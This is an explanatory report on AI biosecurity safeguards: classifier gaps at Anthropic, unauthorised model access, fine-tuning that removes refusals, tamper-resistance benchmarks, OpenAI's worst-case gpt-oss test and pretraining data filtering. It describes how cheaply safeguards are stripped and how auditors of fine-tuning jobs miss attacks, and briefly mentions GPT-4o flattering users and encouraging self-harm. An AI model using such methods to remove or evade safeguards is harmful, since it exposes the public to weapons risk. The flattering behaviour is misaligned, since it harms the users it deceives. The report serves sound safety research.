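### When layers fail together

The case for having several layers is that an attacker has to get past all of them. If two layers each miss 5% of dangerous requests and their errors are independent, together they miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%. Without that assumption, the share that gets through is

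share missed by the first layer × share of those that the second also misses

If two layers each miss 5% of harmful requests and their failures are independent, 0.25% of those requests get through both. If the second layer misses half of what got past the first, 2.5% get through. If both layers have the same weakness, the second may miss everything the first missed, and the full 5% get through. The best and worst cases differ by a factor of 20, and testing each layer separately cannot show which case applies.

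Successive classifiers are unlikely to be fully independent. Two classifiers trained from the same written rules will share any gap in those rules. Attackers also choose their inputs deliberately, so the requests that get past one classifier are not a random sample for the next. Anthropic reports that many of the jailbreaks it knows of exploit overlapping weaknesses. It sees this as an advantage because one fix may block several jailbreaks, but the overlap also means that failures come in clusters.

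According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biology classifiers had not run for 11 months, until April 2026, on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. A single mistaken internal setting had turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious conversations, which disabled the classifiers and the later review that were supposed to back each other up.

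Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could search them afterwards. It used one of its models to review every message that people had sent in the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety tests, leaving 62 others. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the test transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were possibly dual-use. This is only partly reassuring, because staff reviewed only transcripts the model had flagged, and it may have missed some misuse.

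The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It was more troubled by the implication that "there is an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It also raised its February rating of the risk posed by its models from "very low" to "low". The February report had not considered the contractor platforms.

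In a second incident, a few contractors gained unauthorised access to models that included Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable. That model was exposed without its biology classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and shut it off within 90 minutes. Mowshowitz sensibly says that, given these cases, he would suspect anyone who claimed to have beaten the classifiers of having found a route where the classifiers weren't running.

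Anyone who stole the weights would bypass every other layer of protection. Anthropic believes its security would make theft difficult for most attackers, but it excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed groups from that claim. In May 2026 it doubted that it could move its work onto isolated networks within a year or two. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

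### The release pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that an AI system's danger depends heavily on the safeguards its developer builds and how the developer tests them. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported that the pause was meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with development.

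In addition to the release pause, the same essay describes a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that no specific security incident prompted the delay. Amodei still opposes stopping AI development altogether, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

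A developer that doesn't trust its classifiers can instead release the model with a very low blocking threshold and accept many false alarms. Waiting for better classifiers spares legitimate users those false alarms but delays their access to the new model. The pause is costly for a company that had gone public 11 days earlier, so it is some evidence that Anthropic takes the weakness of its filters seriously. It is also voluntary, so Anthropic can end it whenever it judges the filters good enough, and rivals can keep releasing models in the meantime.

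### Can outsiders check any of this?

Most of the evidence about these layers comes from the company that built them. Anthropic withholds parts of its risk report for public safety, including an entire section on its biological safeguards. A full description would help attackers, but readers cannot tell whether the missing passages would strengthen or weaken the company's case.

Anthropic assured the US congressman Greg Casar that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the behaviour seen in three incidents during its cybersecurity testing. Casar replied in a letter that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim while Anthropic withheld the logs. His objection applies equally in biology, to a claim that no one misused an unfiltered channel.

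Outsiders can test a hosted model's safeguards by attacking them, without seeing the classifier's design or the company's logs. The AI Security Institute has done this with Anthropic's biological safeguards. Mowshowitz concluded from the August report that the Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels were. His conclusion favors external testing over relying on the company's own searches, at least before the automated system arrived.

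Attacks from outside address only part of the objection, however. They can show that a classifier is breakable, but not how many legitimate users it blocks or whether it is switched off somewhere the testers don't look. The Institute could have tested Anthropic's public products for all 11 months without discovering the gap on the contractor platforms.

Finding that kind of failure requires access to the company's internal systems and records. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* shows one way to provide it. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed a different part of the February report using a confidential Anthropic document that included an internal review and some monitoring results. Such a document gives outside reviewers more evidence, though the company still chooses what to share.

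Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders based inside the company with what Amodei calls "employee-like access". He wants the law to require them, along with testing by government agencies or by organisations those agencies license. Anthropic's board of independent trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can order an outside review of the risk reports, but The Next Web reported that it had not done so by August 2026. The same article noted that no rival had published anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards, so outsiders know even less about whether other companies have similar gaps.

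## Open weights and fine-tuning: whether safeguards survive changes to the model

A downloaded model does not come with the outer defences that surround a hosted one. A developer may publish a classifier with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can trivially disable it. The only remaining safeguards are in the weights themselves, which users can also change.

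Tamper resistance, a safeguard's ability to survive changes to the model, is separate from resistance to jailbreaks. A model could resist every known jailbreak and still stop refusing harmful requests after a little further training.

A developer also can't take back an open-weight release that goes wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do that with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open-weight models it released that August. Casper and colleagues report that people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month.

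### Fine-tuning services

When a developer sells fine-tuning of a hosted model, the customer uploads examples, and the developer trains the model on them and runs the custom version. A 2024 policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) argued that these services bring the risks of hosted models closer to those of open models, because customers can change how the model behaves.

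The provider still has far more control than the publisher of an open-weight model. It can read the training data, test the finished model and refuse to deploy it. Microsoft screens customers' data and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. If the job finishes, Microsoft tests the resulting model before the customer can use it. OpenAI runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, according to its *Safety checks*.

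A determined customer can get past these checks. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, collected eight kinds of malicious fine-tuning that basic filtering of the training data did not detect. They then built an auditor, a language model that can read the training data and can query and run tests on both the original and fine-tuned models. It gives each fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the provider chooses the score at which to block a job.

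With its full set of tools, the auditor caught the malicious job in 90 of 160 audits (56.2%) and wrongly flagged a harmless job in 1 of 100. Moving the threshold to avoid that one false alarm would have cut the detection rate to 6.2%. A different set of tools caught 45.3% with no false alarms, so the approach is more stable than the drop to 6.2% suggests, but 100 harmless audits are too few to estimate a 1% false alarm rate precisely.

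If one job in 1,000 is malicious, then in every 1,000 jobs the auditor would flag on average 0.56 malicious ones and about 10 benign ones, so about one flagged job in 19 would be malicious. Those odds are much better than for live conversations about biology, and a customer can usually wait a day for a custom model while a person reviews the flag. Some of the false alarms were also useful. Egler and colleagues attribute part of the auditor's error to benign jobs that had accidentally weakened the model's safeguards.

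Standard tests of the finished model, which use a fixed set of harmful questions without examining the training data, did much worse, catching 19.4% of malicious jobs at the same false alarm rate. A provider that checks only whether the new model still refuses familiar requests will therefore miss most of what this auditor found.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, though it did not link the decision to misuse. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations new to fine-tuning could no longer use the platform from 7 May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models.

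### Why a little training undoes a refusal

In 2023 and 2024, several research groups showed that a small amount of further training could remove most of a model's refusals. One group, whose work the Stanford brief summarises, did this to a hosted OpenAI model through the company's public fine-tuning service. The group also found that refusals could weaken even when the training data was harmless and the customer had no bad intent. A company that fine-tunes a model to answer questions about its own products may therefore make it less safe without noticing.

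Fine-tuning adjusts the weights only to fit the new examples, so an earlier behaviour survives only if those examples happen to reinforce it or the adjustments happen not to affect it. A shallow refusal is easier to overwrite than knowledge of biology, because the refusal affects little beyond how an answer begins, while the knowledge is connected to much else that the model does.

The altered models' behaviour fits this account, since they helped with many kinds of harmful request that the researchers had never trained them on. Stanford HAI concluded that fine-tuning had removed guardrails from existing abilities rather than adding new bad behaviour. If so, an attacker doesn't need to know any biology to regain access to the model's knowledge of it.

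### Defences built into the weights

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove by fine-tuning. Some methods strengthen the model's tendency to refuse. Others, called unlearning, try to remove hazardous knowledge from the model after pretraining, for example by scrambling the internal patterns that hazardous text produces. Researchers have also tried teaching models false beliefs about dangerous procedures, though such edits tend to generalise poorly and disturb related knowledge.

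A more ambitious approach includes simulated attacks in the training. The developer repeatedly makes a tampered copy of the model, measures how harmful the copy is, and adjusts the original so that the next copy will be less harmful. In simplified form, training tries to minimise

L(w) = A(w) + λ × H(T(w))

Here *w* is the model's weights, *A* measures how badly the model does on ordinary tasks, *T(w)* is the weights after simulated tampering, and *H* measures how harmful the tampered model is. The number *λ* sets how much general ability the developer will give up for resistance. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), the best-known method of this kind, also applies unlearning first.

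Training a model to resist tampering is difficult because the developer can simulate only some kinds of tampering, and an attacker can choose another. Casper and colleagues note that existing methods each train against a narrow class of attacks. They suggest that more varied training might help, but there may also be a limit to how deeply any method can suppress knowledge the model has already learned.

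### How researchers test tamper resistance

Testers train a protected model further, as an attacker might, and record how much training the safeguard survives. They usually count this in steps, each of which is one adjustment of the weights based on a batch of examples. They must also check whether hazardous knowledge has returned, because a model that has stopped refusing may still lack it. In tests of unlearning, they often do this by asking multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects and checking whether scores rise above chance. Finally, they measure the model's general ability before and after, because a defence is useless to the developer if it ruins the model, and an attacker gains little from tampering that does so.

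Measured resistance to fine-tuning depends heavily on who runs the test. The TAR paper reported that its safeguard withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning in tests with 28 simulated attackers. Casper and colleagues reported that, for defences added after pretraining, the best result confirmed by outside testers was only several hundred steps. Ordinary safety training and unlearning fail within dozens of steps.

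Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined TAR and a second defence, RepNoise, to find the source of this gap. They tested the protected models that the designers had released, using only the kinds of attack that the designers claimed the models could resist. Small differences in how the tests were run changed the results drastically. Results also varied by chance between runs, and in some settings the worst of five runs left RepNoise's model almost as harmful as the unprotected original.

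A single run is weak evidence that a defence works, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If a defence holds in 80% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that it holds five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. An attacker who tries five times will therefore probably get through, even though a designer who tests the defence once will probably see it hold.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared 150 fine-tuned versions of two models and found that fine-tuning made safety scores less consistent. Small differences in safety scores between two defences may therefore be noise.

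Qi and colleagues recommend narrower claims about safeguards, and give household safes as an example. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't mean that the safe can't be opened, but a buyer can use it to judge whether 15 minutes is enough. Readers learn much less from a claim that a model is "tamper-resistant" if it doesn't specify the attacker, the methods and the effort.

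### TamperBench

Designers of defences have each tended to choose their own attacks and measures of harm, so their results are hard to compare. In February 2026, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues released a common test, *TamperBench*. They applied nine kinds of tampering, some harmless in intent, to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of one Llama model to which other researchers had added defences.

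For each pairing of model and attack, the team tried 40 variations and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. Without this limit, one Qwen model became very compliant, but its accuracy fell from 59% to 18%, which would make it a poor assistant for any purpose. Harmfulness is scored from 0 to 1 based on whether an answer complies, how specific it is and how convincing it sounds.

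Every model failed, with a worst result above 0.74 regardless of its family, size or added defence. Among undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the worst results were between 0.86 and 0.90. Size alone doesn't seem to protect a model. The main comparison stopped at 8 billion parameters, but in smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion scored at least as high as their smaller relatives in all but one case, where the difference was 0.01.

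Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven published defences and applied each to three models. On the two models that had been through safety training or similar post-training, Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left average harmfulness after malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended level. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and did not lower it on the other two. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' accuracy from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, which is no better than guessing on a test with up to ten options per question. Even so, the harmfulness of these models after tampering was still at least 0.70.

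The version of TAR that its designers released had a similar problem. It cut the worst-case score by 0.12, but the protected model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected one, a drop that few developers would accept in a model they published. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

Some defences partly succeeded. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the released CRL model averaged 0.26 for harmfulness, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model, so the defence may help a business that does not want to remove the safeguards. A carefully adjusted version of Booster reduced one Qwen model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weakened attack, but it failed against the attack at full strength.

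TamperBench measures whether models comply with harmful requests in general. Its harmfulness score does not show whether an answer about biology is correct, and small models may give confident answers that wouldn't work. The comparison also leaves out models that never learned the hazardous material. TamperBench is good evidence against refusal-based defences, but it does not show conclusively how well other approaches would do. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026) also found published defences weak.

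### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

If safeguards in the weights are likely to fail, a developer can estimate how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which is weak evidence of how dangerous a determined attacker could make it.

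*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which an OpenAI team made versions of gpt-oss-120b that no longer refused requests and were as capable as the team could make them in biology or hacking. The team imagined an attacker who had expert staff and millions of dollars for computing but could not build such a model from scratch. OpenAI did not release the altered versions.

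OpenAI asked whether such an attacker could bring the model up to the company's "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what people could already do with open-weight models. For comparison, it used its hosted model o3, which it had judged to be below High, and open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

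| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | One point better | About level with the best |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek's model |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

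On questions requiring long written answers, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused, while the altered version beat the approximate baseline for human experts. A refusal therefore reveals little about what a model knows. Both versions fell well short of experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. In separate tests by SecureBio, the altered model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web access.

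OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in biology or hacking, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI also found that at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. It accepted that the release might add slightly to biological capabilities but judged the marginal risk small, and it cited these findings as part of its reason for releasing the model.

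The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues didn't try to enhance the others in the same way. But their estimate of the worst case may be too low. They acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools simple, and that a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. Most of the tests also used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

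METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR judged that the company had carried out five of the six most urgent and partly addressed the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for reaching High. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds in advance but did not share them, so outsiders can see how the altered model scored but not what score would have stopped the release.

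The review was narrow. OpenAI would consider only proposals that its staff could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR was also not asked to consider what would happen if someone with more resources than OpenAI's imagined attacker improved the model. It gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the result, which others could build on.

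The news site Transformer raises a related objection in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, calling the approach "a moving target" tied to the company's internal framework. A model can pass because its rivals are already about as capable, and then become part of the baseline for the next release. The result also applies only to the date of the test. OpenAI plans to remove o3, the hosted model it used for comparison, from its developer platform on 11 December 2026, but copies of gpt-oss will stay in circulation while methods for enhancing them improve.

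Even so, this was a much better test than counting refusals, and such tests are still rare. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it against malicious fine-tuning before release.

### Does it help to raise the attacker's cost?

No safeguard in the weights can survive unlimited further training, so the realistic aim is to make removal difficult. According to Casper and colleagues, an attacker might need only minutes of computing and tens of dollars to remove even a safeguard that withstands thousands of training steps. The skill and data required may be bigger obstacles, but nobody has established how much bigger.

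Sharing makes the problem worse. When a company guards a hosted model well, each attacker has to find a way in, and the company can close it again. With an open-weight model, one person can remove the safeguard and publish the altered copy, after which everyone else pays only for the download. Suppose that 1,000 people are able to do this and that each has an independent 0.5% chance of doing so and sharing the result. The chance that at least one of them does is

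1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

or more than 99%. Halving the number of capable people would lower it only to about 92%. To prevent sharing, a defence would have to leave almost nobody both able and willing to remove it.

Transformer reports that hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss appeared after its release, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point describes a pilot test of terrorism-related requests in which altered open-weight models had almost no guardrails left. Websites that host models can remove copies with disabled safeguards but struggle to identify them among so many models.

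Making safeguards harder to remove could still help in some cases. Many people who want a model without refusals have no interest in weapons. They may be writing violent fiction or dislike being lectured, but a would-be poisoner can also use the copies they share. If a developer protected a narrow body of dangerous biology separately from ordinary refusals, removing the refusals might leave that protection in place. Far fewer people would have a reason to restore the biology knowledge, and a website would have a much clearer reason to delete a copy in which someone had restored it. This is a reason to prefer defences that remove knowledge over those that only teach a model to decline. Existing unlearning methods are too easy to reverse to provide this benefit. Filtering the training data looks more promising, though *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of that approach, describes it as useful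 but "not unbreakable".

Delaying an attacker also has some value, as it does with hosted models, but only until the attacker can get an equally capable model some other way, so making a safeguard hold out longer than that has no benefit.

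## Keeping hazardous biology out of the training data

Data filtering removes hazardous material before pretraining so that the model never learns it and cannot include it in a response. A person who wants help with the missing subject has to train the model on it or supply the information with each request.

Filtering hazardous biology out of the training data is attractive for open-weight models because it doesn't need a classifier running alongside the model. Its main drawback is that the papers that would help someone misuse a virus often also help others make a vaccine against it.

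### Refusing, unlearning and never learning

Developers can use three methods to keep a model from explaining how a dangerous virus spreads. Safety training teaches the model to refuse, though it may still contain the answer. Unlearning uses further training to try to erase the answer from a model that has already learned it. Filtering removes the answer from the training data, so the model is never trained on it.

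Circuit breaking, one of the stronger unlearning methods, shows what erasing involves. Let *h(x)* be the original model's internal activity when it reads a text *x*, and *h′(x)* the altered model's. In simplified form, training tries to minimise

‖h′(a) − h(a)‖² + max(0, cos(h′(b), h(b)))

where *a* is harmless text and *b* is hazardous text. The first term keeps the model's activity on harmless text as it was. The second pushes its activity on hazardous text to a right angle from the old direction, where the cosine is 0, so that the later stages of the model can no longer make use of it.

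The weakness is that the model keeps most of what it learned in pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* quotes a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and leaves the abilities in place. Removing the wrapper takes far less training than teaching the model virology. EleutherAI, the research group that led the study, argues in its article on *Deep Ignorance* that suppressing knowledge after pretraining is plausible only when people use the model through interfaces the developer monitors.

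### How Deep Ignorance filtered its data

EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford released *Deep Ignorance* in August 2025. The paper examines whether a fairly simple filter on the training data could keep a model from learning hazardous biology, and how long the model would remain ignorant if someone deliberately tried to teach it the material.

The first stage of the filter checks each document against a list of keywords, which a language model extracted from about 24,000 documents on sensitive biology. A document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training data. This stage takes little compute and cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents. In the second stage, a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents separates the remaining documents that are about hazardous biology from those that only use some of the same words.

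The team built a strong and a weak version of the filter. The strong version dropped everything the keyword list flagged, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main training run and 9.36% in a shorter final phase on higher-quality text. The weak version treated the main run in the same way but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed only 4.96%. The classifier therefore cleared nearly half of the documents that the keywords had caught:

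(9.36 − 4.96) / 9.36 ≈ 47%

If the classifier's labels were correct, almost half of what the strong filter discarded in that phase was harmless. The team chose to over-filter because missing a document could leave hazardous information in the training data, while wrongly discarding one removes a little useful text. Running the classifier took under 1% of the computation used to train a model.

The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights). Every model was trained on 550 billion tokens, and those with filtered data repeated a little of it to replace what the filter had removed. Because the models differed mainly in their data, the team could attribute differences in their knowledge to the filter. Few studies of safeguards can do this, since pretraining is expensive and most researchers have to start from a model someone else has trained.

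### What the filtered models knew

Testing directly for dangerous knowledge would mean writing down dangerous questions and answers, so the team used a public stand-in, WMDP-Bio. Experts wrote its multiple-choice questions to cover knowledge that is close to biological weapons but harmless in itself. A model that does badly on the test probably lacks the more dangerous knowledge too, but a high score is not enough to tell whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

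A model can also score well above chance on the test without knowing the answers, since always choosing the longest one scores 46%, against 25% for random guessing. The team therefore kept 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the choices alone. It also used a harder format, with 1,076 questions, in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder format. They scored below the unfiltered model on ordinary multiple choice, but circuit breaking, an unlearning method, lowered scores even more. So filtering is not clearly better than unlearning at hiding knowledge from someone who only asks questions.

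The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. The general knowledge test covered 53 subjects outside biology, and the team scored high-school and college biology separately. The team left virology and medical genetics out of its tests of the knowledge a model should keep, because they overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. That was reasonable for the experiment, but the finding that filtering did little damage to other knowledge therefore doesn't cover the subjects where a working virologist would notice the damage most.

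Anthropic ran a similar experiment covering a wider range of weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reported that filtering preserved useful abilities while cutting the model's accuracy above chance on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%. On a four-choice test, where guessing scores 25%, a cut of that size would lower a score of 50% to about 42%, so much of the knowledge would remain.

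### How long the ignorance lasts

The main result is that the filtered models were over ten times more resistant to tampering than models protected by circuit breaking. The team tested this by training the models further on text related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. At the time, nobody had published a longer attack of this kind on a model of comparable size. Harmless fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore hazardous knowledge in the filtered models. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own business is therefore unlikely to weaken the safeguard by accident.

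The University of Oxford (2025) announced that the filtered model had withstood the 10,000 steps. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, cite the same experiment to show what it takes to recover the lost ability, and put the price below $100. They assume that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to train a model, which many people do not.

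Whichever description is better, a safeguard can withstand ten times as much training as any other and still be easy to remove, because training a model of this size takes so little compute. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the model's original training data. Oxford's further statement that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even with more training, goes too far, because a filtered model can learn biology from new text in the same way that it learned everything else.

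The team also tried to improve on filtering by adding false information about biological threats to the final phase of training. This gave no convincing benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores on the test. The team suspects that reading text that resembled real biology made the models better at guessing, even though its facts were wrong.

### Information from outside the model

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions about research papers, asking each one with and without the paper's abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, even though they had not learned the facts in training.

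Filtered models can still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, which is a serious limit now that models routinely search the web. Circuit breaking helped, since models trained with it struggled to use the information even when it was supplied. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no combination of defenses withstood attacks in which the team both retrained the model and supplied the information.

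*Deep Ignorance* partly defends filtering on this point by arguing that if a search tool can find the information, a person can too, so the model adds less. That is fair for a single fact, but less convincing for a long project in which the hard part is working out which of a hundred papers matter and how they fit together.

The same limit could be useful for a hosted model. A developer could train the model without the hazardous material, keep that material in a separate database, and connect the two only for verified users.

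### Does filtering suit the largest models?

Some researchers at frontier companies doubt that filtering is the right tool for models like Claude or ChatGPT. They expect it to become brittle as models get better at doing their own research. They prefer classifiers, which a developer can update when a new threat or jailbreak appears, whereas changing what a filter removed requires pretraining the model again.

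They also object that filtering removes useful biology. A classifier can block a virology question from an anonymous user and allow it from a vaccine laboratory, while a filtered model gives both the same poor answer. Anthropic's arrangement, in which Fable and Mythos are one model with different safeguards, would not work if the knowledge were missing from the weights.

Maiwald and colleagues describe a training technique that confines dual-use knowledge to a small part of the network. The developer may then be able to remove that part before releasing the model widely and keep a complete copy for trusted users. Researchers have tried this on models of up to 5 billion parameters.

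The claim that better reasoning will fill the gaps is harder to assess. The published evidence on scale suggests the opposite. Maiwald and colleagues cite two studies of language models in which filtering reduced the targeted ability more in larger models. But even the largest of those models is far smaller than frontier models, and none could plan and carry out research.

Filtering should be more effective for specific experimental findings than for general techniques. A model that reasons well might reconstruct a general method from related fields left in the training data, but it could not deduce how one particular virus behaves, because that is an accident of evolution that somebody had to observe. Nobody seems to have published a test of this prediction on a frontier model.

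Supporters of filtering can argue for it without claiming that it replaces classifiers. It costs little to run, and it would still work if someone stole the model's weights or if the classifiers were off, as they were for 11 months on the platforms Anthropic's contractors used. O'Brien, who co-led *Deep Ignorance*, says filtering appears effective but acknowledges limitations and open questions.

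Better evidence would help both sides. Several frontier developers have said they filter harmful content from their training data, but when *Deep Ignorance* came out, none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that the filtering worked. If a company reports that filtering gave disappointing results, the report is hard to interpret without knowing how good the filter was and how much related biology the model failed to learn.

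### Models trained on DNA and proteins

A biological design model learns from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and DNA as a string in a four-letter alphabet. The developer hides some of the letters, or cuts the string short, and trains the model to predict what is missing. To predict well, the model has to learn patterns that evolution has left in the sequences, such as which parts of a protein can change without breaking it.

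Researchers use such models to predict a protein's shape, to estimate what a mutation will do, and to design new proteins, drugs and genetic sequences. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* singles out a smaller group of models that predict the properties of pathogens, such as how easily a virus spreads or whether it resists drugs. Those predictions help people who track outbreaks, but could also help someone trying to make a virus more dangerous.

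Biosecurity researchers used to distinguish the risk that chatbots would help beginners do what experts already could from the risk that design models would help experts go further. RAND notes that using biological tools in a complicated project is widely understood to require deep expertise, but that AI agents able to choose and run the tools may lower that requirement.

Biological sequence models are much smaller than chatbots and cheaper to train and modify, and developers usually publish their weights. Refusal training is hard to apply to them because users enter sequences rather than requests in plain language. Data filtering has therefore become the usual safeguard.

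Evo 2, a large model trained on DNA from across the living world, is the best-known case. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants, because they wanted to share the model openly without spreading the ability to design viruses that cause disease in people. ESM3's developers removed a large set of viral proteins from the training data for the open version of their protein model. That version became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but barely worse for other proteins.

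### Two warnings about relying on the filter

In October 2025, a team that included researchers from Scale AI and Princeton introduced BioRiskEval, a set of tests for how well a DNA model understands viruses. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that current data filtering may not be particularly effective, because further training can sometimes restore the missing knowledge quickly and some of the relevant signal may be in the model despite the filter. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson see a particular risk in open-weight models such as Evo 2.

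The second warning came in April 2026 from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that filtering alone is "increasingly brittle" because AI coding agents can now do much of the technical work of modifying a biological model. Their evidence includes a small trial in which a person with no biology background partly reversed the filtering in Evo 2 with an agent's help.

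The trial is suggestive at most, because the person was an experienced AI engineer, there was no comparison group, and the improvement on viruses outside the new training data was not statistically significant. Righetti and colleagues think the altered model poses little danger, since other public models already do better on some tasks relevant to misuse. They worry that a more capable model might be released with the same kind of protection.

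They want developers of powerful design models to verify who uses them, and developers of coding agents to test whether their products would help someone modify or build a dangerous design model. Safety testing of biological models is also rare. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a commitment to test before release, but Righetti and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Epoch AI that developers have done so for fewer than 2.5% of models.

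### The Institute's test of filtering in protein models

Nobody outside Evo 2's development team could say exactly how much the filtering had weakened the model, because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the AI Security Institute, solved this problem by training filtered and unfiltered models based on the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

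Filtering reduced the benefit of larger model size far more on viral proteins than on other proteins. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect and were scored on how well their ranking matched laboratory measurements, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. The filtered models therefore got only about 36% of the benefit of being larger on viral proteins, compared with 99% on other proteins.

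The 36% figure is imprecise, with a plausible range of 13% to 60%. One family of viruses accounted for most of the damage, and in the largest model it was the only family for which the researchers could be confident that mutation predictions had got worse. Broader filtering also brought diminishing returns. In the 650-million-parameter model, removing 42 times as many proteins made the filter's effect on predicting viral sequences only about 1.6 times as large.

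Further training on the missing proteins undid the protection. It restored the lost performance at every model size, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), published with the paper on 26 October, calls filtering effective and selective but "not necessarily durable". It adds that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a justification for releasing weights, an argument that these results weaken.

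Recovery cost more for larger models, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger ones. The model with 3 billion parameters was 4.6 times larger than the one with 650 million, and recovery cost about 3 to 6 times as much. If cost continued to rise roughly in line with size, restoring a model 100 times larger than the biggest one tested would cost several thousand dollars, enough to deter a casual user but not a funded group.

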